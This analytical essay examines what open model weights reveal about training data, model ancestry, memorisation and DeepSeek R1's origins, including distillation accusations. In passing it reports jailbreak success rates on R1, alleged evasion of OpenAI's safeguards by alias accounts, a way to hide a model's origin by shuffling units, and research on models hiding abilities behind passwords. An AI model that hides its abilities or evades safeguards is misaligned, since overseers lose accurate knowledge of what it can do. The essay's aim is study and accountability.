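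Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes the tokenizer of its open-weight models as an extension of GPT-4o's, so the 39% figure is weak evidence about the text those models learned from. DeepSeek's tokenizer may be more informative, since *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as trained on the company's own pretraining data, but Hayase and colleagues didn't analyse it. Developers could hinder such analysis by withholding the merge list. According to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), a model can run without the list, and the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit.

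Merge order is much less useful for finding out whether the text included a particular dataset. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) looks at rare tokens instead. Suppose a string must appear 1,000 times to become a token, and it appears 400 times in the dataset and 800 times in the rest of the text. It becomes a token only if the developer included the dataset. A string that appears 50,000 times elsewhere becomes a token either way, so finding it in the vocabulary is not evidence that the dataset was included.

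They applied this idea by training 8 to 20 tokenizers of their own on similar text and measuring how much of the dataset consists of tokens that few of those tokenizers contain. Their method beat the best earlier one on overall accuracy, but it did worse in some comparisons when they allowed only 1% false positives. A low false-positive rate matters most to anyone planning to accuse a developer of using a dataset.

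### Tokens the model rarely saw

A model has a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Training mainly changes a row when its token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If a string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the model's training text, its row stays near its random starting values or shrinks. Land and Bartolo showed in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) that researchers can find such tokens automatically from the row's size (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

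These tokens can make a model behave erratically, so researchers call them glitch tokens. They can also indicate where the tokenizer's training text came from. In StarCoder2, a programming model, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes this to the tokenizer overfitting to large code repositories.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) measured the size of each row in gpt-oss's embedding matrix. About 936 rows were very small, with sizes around 2. Nearly all of them belonged to reserved tokens or to bytes that don't occur in ordinary text, so OpenAI's training had probably never used them. Among tokens with characters outside the basic English set, some of the largest rows belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

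The phrases must have been common in the tokenizer's training text, or they would not have become tokens. To test whether they were also in the models' training data, Finke asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models, which share most of their vocabulary, to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. A model receives each phrase as a single token and can't work out its meaning from the characters, so a correct translation is good evidence that the model was trained on the phrase. All the models recognised a phrase meaning "watch explicit videos for free", but they failed on many others.

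A failure is weaker evidence, because a model may not learn a phrase it saw only a few times. The models did better on phrases with more GitHub search results (a correlation of 0.448). GitHub may therefore have been a source, but those phrases may also be more common everywhere. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) estimates how much of GPT-4o's Chinese data was polluted in this way, but only OpenAI could check that figure.

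Finke also suggests using the unused rows to estimate the number of training steps. If weight decay multiplies a row by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then after n steps

size = starting size × (1 − ηλ)^n.

With ηλ at 0.00001, a row would shrink to 37% of its starting size after 100,000 steps. The calculation requires the starting size and both settings. It also assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to these rows in the usual way. One reader of the analysis questioned that assumption and objected that too many things affect a row's size for it to be conclusive.

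Later work supports that objection. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares row sizes in four recent open-weight models with token frequencies in 540 megabytes of public text. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 rows that Alibaba added only as padding and that no text can ever use. Their typical size is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In all four models, the same 13 byte tokens look untrained, and those bytes can never occur in valid text.

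Row size therefore separated tokens that had never appeared in the models' training data from the rest, but it was a less reliable measure of how often a token had appeared. For the bytes that spell out rare characters, frequencies estimated from row size were within about 12% of the text-based figure for one model and within a factor of four for another. For the other two models, they were 50 to 60 times too low. Row size increases with frequency up to a point and then falls, and that point differs between models. The large rows Finke found therefore don't show how often those phrases appeared in gpt-oss's training data.

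### Was one model built from another?

Developers start training from random weights, so two models trained separately have different weights even if they learned from the same data, but a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's structure. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this difference to build a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently.

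Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the output. Their order is an accident of the random start. Unit 57 in one model should therefore resemble unit 57 in another only if the two models share an ancestor. The test works like this:

1. Pair each unit in one model's layer with a unit in the other model's layer, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
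2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
3. Calculate the probability that two independent models would match at least this well, called the p-value.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

For the second step they use the rank correlation

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. With five units, suppose units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Then Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. If they pair with 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, Σd² is 26 and r is −0.3. Five units could line up by luck, but thousands almost certainly couldn't.

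Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama-7B and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. The developers of one of these models, Llemma, had started from Llama 2's weights and trained it on 750 billion more tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

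As a control, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts. The test found no relationship between them, because it detects inherited weights rather than shared data. Distilled models also count as independent of their teachers. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 should therefore test as a relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not of R1, and no test of this kind could settle whether R1 itself learned from OpenAI's outputs.

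Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, does this twice using different sets of activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling doesn't defeat this test because it must rearrange both sets of activations in the same way. The test works on models with different designs and still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

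Newer methods also do well on benchmarks. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated true descendants from independent and distilled models in their tests, and their score didn't change when they disguised the weights without changing the model's behaviour. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared over 110 pairs and could also tell closely related models apart. Tests that use only a model's outputs are less specific, and *TokenPrint* (2026) warns that they can't reliably establish exact origins.

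Even a test that rarely flags unrelated models can produce many false matches in a large search. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports an output-based screening test that found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that false-positive rate, searching the roughly 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 for descendants of a single model would wrongly flag about 1,200 of them.

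That figure for Hugging Face comes from *modelDNA* by Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), who built a public tool for checking a model's ancestry. They consider a false accusation the worst error the tool could make, so it often gives no verdict. In a test on 15 models with documented histories, it identified the correct parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates, with no false positives.

The tool can also work out how much each parent model contributed to a merged model, which is made by averaging the parents' weights. If a merge has two parents, and a weight is 0.2 in the first, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the merged model, the merge was 75% the first parent and 25% the second. Using about 500,000 sampled weights, Bin Adil and Aamir came within 0.011 of the published proportions for one merge.

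### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that it had presented as its own work. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper about the model on GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning that it had built a larger mixture of experts from Qwen's weights and then continued training.

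The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices. This gave them four curves per model, one for each type of matrix, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size, then measured how closely one model's curves followed another's.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models the group compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked models with known histories, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and found that the curves stayed similar.

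Critics also cited Huawei's published code, which still contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025) and that it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source work, but said it had followed the licences (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

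Code reuse could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse another's code without using its weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation of 0.927. That correlation isn't the probability that Huawei copied the model, and 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated models would score that high. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, although others scored only 0.4.

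Zhang and Goldstein (2025) later reported in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on a benchmark of model ancestry. This makes the accusation more plausible, but it doesn't show that HonestAGI's calculation for Pangu was correct.

HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Writing a year later, Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. The similarity is substantial evidence against Huawei's account, but not proof. A test that matches individual units or weights would be more convincing than one that compares a few summary curves.

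### Can fine-tuning bring back a base model?

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason and answer questions before releasing it, so outsiders can't see what its base model was like. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller gpt-oss model that continues ordinary text. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* described this as returning the model to its base version.

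Morris used low-rank fine-tuning, which limits how much the weights can change. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all one million numbers in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix independently. At rank 16, the change must be the product of a 1,000-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-1,000 matrix, which together have only 32,000 numbers. According to the model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris applied this to parts of three layers. The training adjusted about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's total.

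Such a small change suggests that gpt-oss had kept most of its ability to continue ordinary text. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments, too, a little training was often enough to bring back a hidden ability.

The objection is that Morris taught gpt-oss to behave like a base model but didn't recover the original. Many different sets of weights can produce similar text, and most of the new model's weights are still the ones OpenAI trained for reasoning. The model card describes the model more modestly than VentureBeat did, as fine-tuned "to function as a base model".

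The difference matters for research on where reasoning comes from. DeepSeek had published V3-Base, so Liu and colleagues could show that its outputs already included self-checking. If the outputs of Morris's model did too, the behavior might be left over from OpenAI's later training. Nobody can measure how close Morris's model is to OpenAI's original without access to the original. But researchers could test the method by applying the same fine-tuning to R1 and comparing the result with V3-Base.

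### Memorised books

Researchers have tested models for memorised books much as they tested Qwen2.5 for MATH-500 questions.

With the weights, researchers can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage exactly by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model will write the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure falls to 0.5%. At 30%, it is less than one in a trillion trillion. A long exact match is therefore very unlikely to be luck, unless the passage is predictable, such as a list of numbers.

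*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and could produce nearly the entire text when given the book's first few words.

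The result leaves little doubt that the book's text was in Llama's training data. It doesn't show where Meta got the text or how many copies the data contained.

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers may have used the wrong prompt, or the model may have learned the plot and style without the exact words. Later training may also have made it less likely to quote. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a book was in the training data, and that a model can recite 5% of the books it trained on. If the model can't recite this book, the chance that it was in the data falls only to about 49%.

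Models are also too small to store all their training text. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on about 22 tokens per parameter. The model can't have memorised more than a small part of that text word for word, so an extraction test would miss most of it.

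## Which questions cannot be answered without the training details?

Outsiders who have a model's weights can answer most questions about what the model does. To find out why the model behaves that way, they usually need the training data, or a second model trained the same way except for one change. R1 is an unusually good test of this limit because DeepSeek published much more about its training in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. By then, outsiders had been right about most of R1's behaviour and some of its causes. The new details left other causes unsettled, including whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models.

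### Claims about behaviour and claims about causes

Michaelov and colleagues sort scientific claims about language models by how much access each kind requires. The table simplifies their categories and adds examples from research on R1.

| Kind of claim | Are open weights enough? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something at least once | Yes | R1 can write a jailbreak for another model |
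| The model found a solution that people can check | Yes | A program written by R1 passes its tests |
| How well the model does | Yes | R1 averaged 2.0 points out of 42 on olympiad proofs |
| How it compares with another model | Yes | R1 gives more harmful answers than V3 |
| Why it behaves as it does | Sometimes | R1 rechecks its work because of reinforcement learning |

Marjanović and colleagues encountered the problem in the last row when they acknowledged that R1's humanlike phrasing might come from examples it was trained to imitate. Researchers cannot tell from the weights whether the phrasing came from those examples or from reinforcement learning.

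A claim about a cause is really a comparison between two models:

effect of an ingredient = score of a model trained with it − score of the same model trained without it.

Developers normally publish only one of the two models. Even a developer that trains both must allow for chance, since two runs with the same data and different random starts give slightly different models. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. Michaelov and colleagues therefore list repeated runs, along with training data and checkpoints, among the things that support stronger conclusions.

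DeepSeek published one useful pair of models, V3-Base and R1-Zero. R1-Zero is V3-Base plus reinforcement learning, so any difference between them comes from that training as a whole, but comparing them can't show which part of the training was responsible. For example, R1-Zero hardly ever wrote "wait" early in training and began to write it often only after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learns different kinds of reflection at different stages. But DeepSeek also doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, and the extra room may have caused much of the increase. A second run with the old limit would help settle this.

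### What the Nature paper added

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. The long supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* breaks down the data DeepSeek used after V3-Base:

| Subject | Questions for reinforcement learning | Examples for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 |
| Code | 17,000 | 211,129 |
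| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 |
| General | 66,000 | 177,812 |

The breakdown isn't entirely consistent. It gives 17,000 code questions, while the accompanying description mentions 17,000 competition problems and another 8,000 bugs to fix.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. Six months before DeepSeek disclosed this, Petrov and colleagues had guessed that R1 wrote poor proofs partly because its training rewarded final answers. They were right about the training and are probably right about its effect, though confirming the effect would require a version of R1 trained on proofs.

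DeepSeek says R1's results on software engineering were modest because it had very little reinforcement learning data of that kind, and it expected the next version to improve. METR similarly suspected that some basic training in computer tasks would help R1.

Marjanović and colleagues' suspicion about phrasing was also correct. DeepSeek preferred chains that began by understanding the problem, then reasoned in detail with some reflection and checking, all in the first person. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". According to the supplement, the vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and could lead users to trust the model too much.

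The preferred order also resembles the stages that Marjanović and colleagues found in R1's chains, in which the model defines the problem, works to a first answer and then rechecks it. They described the pattern accurately, but a reader who concluded that R1 had discovered it for itself would have been at least partly wrong.

Outsiders did best on safety, where they needed only the model's answers. Marjanović and colleagues had measured harmful responses to 30% of requests for R1 and 18% for V3. DeepSeek's own tests, with different questions, gave 25.2% and 17.6%. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, the rates rose to 85.9% and 36.4%. DeepSeek runs a "risk control system" on its own service, which cut R1's rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%. The download doesn't include that system, so people who run R1 themselves get the 85.9% rate under jailbreaks unless they add something similar.

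At least one outside claim looks weaker after the disclosure. Hu and colleagues' replication on Qwen2.5-32B took only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but each step was much larger. DeepSeek has now confirmed that its run used 512 answers per step, or a little more than 5 million in total. The replication used nearly twice as many answers, 9.8 million.

### What each training stage contributed

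R1's four training stages produced three intermediate models that DeepSeek never released. The supplement gives their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. All three models solved nearly every easy problem, so the table shows only results on the harder ones.

| Model | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| After the cold start | 73.3% | 23.2% |
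| After the first round of reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| R1, after the last round | 83.5% | 34.4% |

The last round of reinforcement learning added little to R1's performance on this test. Outsiders could not have worked this out from R1's weights, which contain only the end result of training.

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. For the 800,000-example stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it to imitate solutions written by the model in the third row. The new model did about as well as the one it imitated, so nearly all of the programming ability that reinforcement learning had produced could pass to another model through text alone. We therefore can't tell from R1's high scores whether its training text came from DeepSeek's own models or from someone else's.

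### Contamination and cost

DeepSeek described two safeguards against contamination. It removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with a test question or its reference solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its later mathematics training data only from competitions held before 2023.

This kind of filter misses reworded questions. The MATH-500 question about perfect powers begins, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" A web page that asks readers to "count the whole numbers above one for which 2²⁴ has an exact root of that order" shares no run of ten words with the question, so the filter would keep it. DeepSeek acknowledges this weakness and that tests released before 2024 may be contaminated.

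Outsiders had been unable to tell either way. METR's check of V3 on reworded science questions found no sign of memorisation, and nobody had published a test of V3-Base like the one that exposed contamination in Qwen2.5. DeepSeek added some evidence by running R1 on 15 questions from AIME 2025, a contest held after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and o1 averaged 12.0. Compared with AIME 2024, R1's score fell by 4.5 percentage points and o1's rose by 0.8, so R1 lost 5.3 points relative to o1. With only 15 questions, the standard error of R1's new score is about 11 points, so the result gives no sign of serious contamination but can't rule out a moderate amount. Anyone with the weights can repeat the test on later contests.

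The weights contain no record of what they cost. DeepSeek reports 147,000 hours of processor time for R1, which at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour comes to $294,000:

| | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The base model for DeepSeek's R1 cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Headlines that gave $300,000 as the price of R1 left out that amount, which was about 95% of the total.

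Outsiders can check whether the reported figures are consistent. DeepSeek used 512 processors for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, which matches the reported total of 101,000 processor-hours. The run produced about 5.3 million answers, so each took roughly 69 seconds of processor time for generation and training combined. An engineer can judge whether that speed is plausible. But the figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments, such as those DeepSeek ran on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, and no outsider can check how many runs failed.

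### Was self-checking new?

In January 2025, DeepSeek presented self-checking as something R1-Zero developed during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues then found it in V3-Base's answers. DeepSeek's supplement largely supports their finding. It says V3-Base had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" (text that works through a problem step by step) because its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this let V3-Base produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning then selected the good ones.

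That head start matters because a model that gets every attempt at a question wrong receives no reward and learns nothing from it, as Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper, explains in Science News. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question, so its early learning depended on the base model's pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of learning something from it in one round. At 1% the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. A base model that had never seen worked solutions might have made almost no progress on hard problems.

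V3-Base could have learned self-checking from text written by people or by other models. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's training text, and OpenAI released o1-preview that September. If the cutoff is right, V3-Base could not have learned this from the published output of OpenAI's reasoning models, although it could have learned it from older chat models. Outsiders can partly check the date by asking V3-Base about events from the autumn of 2024. Accurate, detailed answers would show that the cutoff is wrong, while a failure to answer would be weaker evidence that it is right.

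DeepSeek also tried something close to a comparison run. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the method can work without any text from o1.

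This result is weaker evidence about self-checking. Alibaba has not published the model's training data, so DeepSeek couldn't search it for worked solutions that include checks. The table also omits the base model's score, and the trained model's 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

DeepSeek's other evidence is a count of reflective words such as "wait", "but", "check" and "however", which rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training. The words must have been there at the start for the count to multiply, which again fits with what Liu and colleagues found. They also found that R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long as V3-Base's, which suggests a simpler reason for the increase. If the answers in DeepSeek's count lengthened as much, reflective words became no more common relative to answer length. "Wait" is an exception, since it went from almost never appearing to appearing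 often.

The decisive experiment would be to remove the worked solutions from V3-Base's training text, retrain the base model, and repeat the reinforcement learning. Only DeepSeek has the text, and retraining the base model would cost millions of dollars.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

DeepSeek also acknowledges in the supplement that some web pages in V3-Base's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not intentionally add OpenAI's output during the last phase of base training, called the "cooldown". When the paper's referees asked about R1 itself, DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American.

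The dispute began in January 2025, when media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had done just that. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, made an early attempt to settle it from outside by comparing writing styles. It trained three classifiers to recognise the style of several models and counted a match only when all three agreed. Tech.co's *Study* reports that 74.2% of DeepSeek's text matched OpenAI's style. Even if the classifiers' false-positive rate was 0.04%, as Copyleaks claimed, the finding doesn't show how the model acquired that style. A model could pick it up from ChatGPT answers posted online or from answers a developer collected on purpose.

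Most of the later evidence came from the companies' own records. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (April 2025) announced a report that accused DeepSeek of training on unlawfully obtained material. According to CyberScoop, the report includes industry claims that DeepSeek employees bought "dozens" of accounts under aliases. An OpenAI executive told the committee that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around OpenAI's safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs".

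In February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to collect output from OpenAI's models and train R1's successor on it (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek. Anthropic had traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and request data, in some cases to particular researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning.

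Some of the prompts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek asked for "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic infers that the aim was to train DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects. If the attribution is right, the prompts may help explain how a political slant gets into a model like DeepSeek's, which nobody could tell from the weights. But Anthropic gives no dates for the exchanges and doesn't mention R1.

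The number of exchanges isn't enough to tell how much they helped. If each one became a training example as long as R1's average of 5,355 tokens, they would total about 0.8 billion tokens, which is a fifth of the size of R1's fine-tuning data but only 0.005% of V3-Base's training text. They could therefore have made a real difference in fine-tuning but would probably have had a negligible effect in base training.

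### The September 2026 advisory

The US government made the accusation official in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek and five other developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and describe distillation as the core of the developers' strategy. They say DeepSeek's campaign began no later than late 2024 and that its R1 and V3 models benefited.

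The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at most three or four of them, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, existed when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, which is also too late for the advisory's own "mid-2025". The later models could have contributed only to updates such as R1-0528 or V3.1, which the advisory doesn't distinguish from the original models.

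The list also omits o1, the obvious source for anyone trying to copy a model's reasoning in late 2024. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, so customers would have received only answers and summaries.

DeepSeek's denial is also narrow. As reported, it covers reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It doesn't cover output from other companies' models, or the roughly 178,000 general examples such as writing and role-play, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek could have copied examples of legal work, creative writing and question answering, which are all on the advisory's list of skills, without its statement to the referees being false.

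*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That addresses the charge that distillation is wrong in itself, but not the charge that DeepSeek used false accounts to do it.

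Two months earlier, researchers had raised a similar objection to American claims about another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that they pointed to a lack of evidence.

Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's denial as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure it was true, but thought other groups' replications had shown that DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications are a good reason to think DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but it could still have done so. Many of them also started from Qwen models, whose own training data is private.

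Just Security says the 2026 disclosures make clear that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may well be right for later models. For the original R1, the public evidence shows that V3-Base was trained on some OpenAI output from the web, but it doesn't establish whether DeepSeek also used such output deliberately.

### What evidence could decide the dispute

The ancestry tests that compare two models' weights are no help here, because a model that learns from another's text inherits none of its weights. Several other kinds of evidence would help:

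| Evidence | What it could show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Account records from before January 2025 | Whether DeepSeek collected outputs in time for R1 | The American companies |
| R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples and its cold-start data | What R1 imitated | DeepSeek |
| Matching passages in the two | Whether R1 trained on the collected outputs | Nobody, unless both sides cooperate |
| A V3-Base trained without AI-written web pages | How much those pages contributed | Nobody |

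An auditor could look for matches without either side revealing its files. Each side would convert its passages into short codes, called hashes, that are the same only when the passages are identical, and the auditor would compare the codes. A match on long passages would be strong evidence of copying. Finding no matches would be weaker evidence against it, since DeepSeek had a language model rewrite its cold-start examples and may have rewritten others.

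Open weights could be more useful in future cases. The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the text less useful for training, and these alterations could also serve as markers. Suppose a company answers suspicious accounts with an odd but harmless phrase that appears nowhere else. If a model released later gives that phrase a far higher probability than unrelated models do, it probably trained on those answers or on copies of them. The company has to plant the phrase in advance, so it is too late to try this on R1.

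### Did the Nature paper reveal enough?

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, by an AI governance researcher who also published a formal critique, argues that DeepSeek's paper doesn't adequately document its training data. The author compares the paper to a chemistry experiment that doesn't name its reagents. The supplement gives the number of maths and code problems but, in the author's view, leaves out where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, and whether they raise questions of bias or copyright. The author proposes a standard form for documenting such data.

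The complaint is fair for most of the data, though a little overstated. The supplement names some sources, including 5,151 problems from the programming site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and it traces the bug-fixing tasks to GitHub. It gives much less detail about the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3-Base, which it describes as "plain web pages and e-books". Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* sets that description beside another company statement, which describes proprietary datasets licensed from outside suppliers. Both can be true if the licensed data went into other models or consisted of e-books, but outsiders can't tell which is the case.

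Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose far more than AI companies usually do. Scientific American describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added technical details, described the kinds of data it had used, expanded on safety and toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model. Tunstall called this "a very welcome precedent", and Kambhampati thinks DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

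The two views are based on different standards. Outside teams now have most of the settings they need to try the method, which they didn't have in January 2025, but they still lack the data they need to find out why R1 behaves as it does. Referees can question a company and check whether its answers are consistent, but nobody can rerun the training from the published data.

### A comparison only the developer could make

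Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The drop doubles the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still scores 48 points above its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points for the higher score. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore survived the removal, perhaps because much of it comes from general programming skill.

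Outsiders have had the weights since 4 November and can measure the lower score on any test they can obtain. The higher score depends on a version trained with the removed material, so they have to rely on Moonshot's report of it. They would also need to know whether the two versions were otherwise the same, because any other change could account for part of the 9.5 points.

Researchers can still use the weights to run a related test that may matter more for safety. They could fine-tune the released model on a small number of hacking examples and measure how quickly its score rises. A jump after a few examples would suggest that the model still had the ability, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments. A slow rise would suggest that removing the material had left a real gap, which an attacker would need more data and money to fill.

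### Fully open models as controls

Researchers who want to study what in training causes a model's behavior without a company's help can use a fully open model, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. They can search its training text for worked solutions that contain phrases like "let me check", count and remove them, and train again from an earlier checkpoint. The Pythia family includes training runs repeated from different random starts, which show how much a result varies by chance.

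Mao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards depended on this kind of access because it compared OLMo-2 checkpoints from before and after the last phase of base training began. The later checkpoint gained much more from the same answers, so this short phase had made the model more responsive to reinforcement learning.

V3-Base went through a similar phase, called the cooldown. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the cooldown text. The OLMo result suggests that this text could matter a great deal for R1's reasoning. DeepSeek has not published the text or a checkpoint from before the cooldown, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on V3-Base.

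The Olmo result may not apply to R1 either. The two base models were trained on different text, and V3-Base's was mostly Chinese and English. Olmo 3 came out ten months after R1, so its web text may include reasoning generated by R1. That would make Olmo 3 a poor control for testing whether self-checking can arise without such examples.

Size is another problem, because Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion parameters and V3-Base has 671 billion. DeepSeek reports that in its early attempts, reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. It saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. The exception was its run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which worked, probably because that model had so much mathematical training. If a small open model fails to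 learn self-checking, researchers still have to find out whether its data or its size was responsible.
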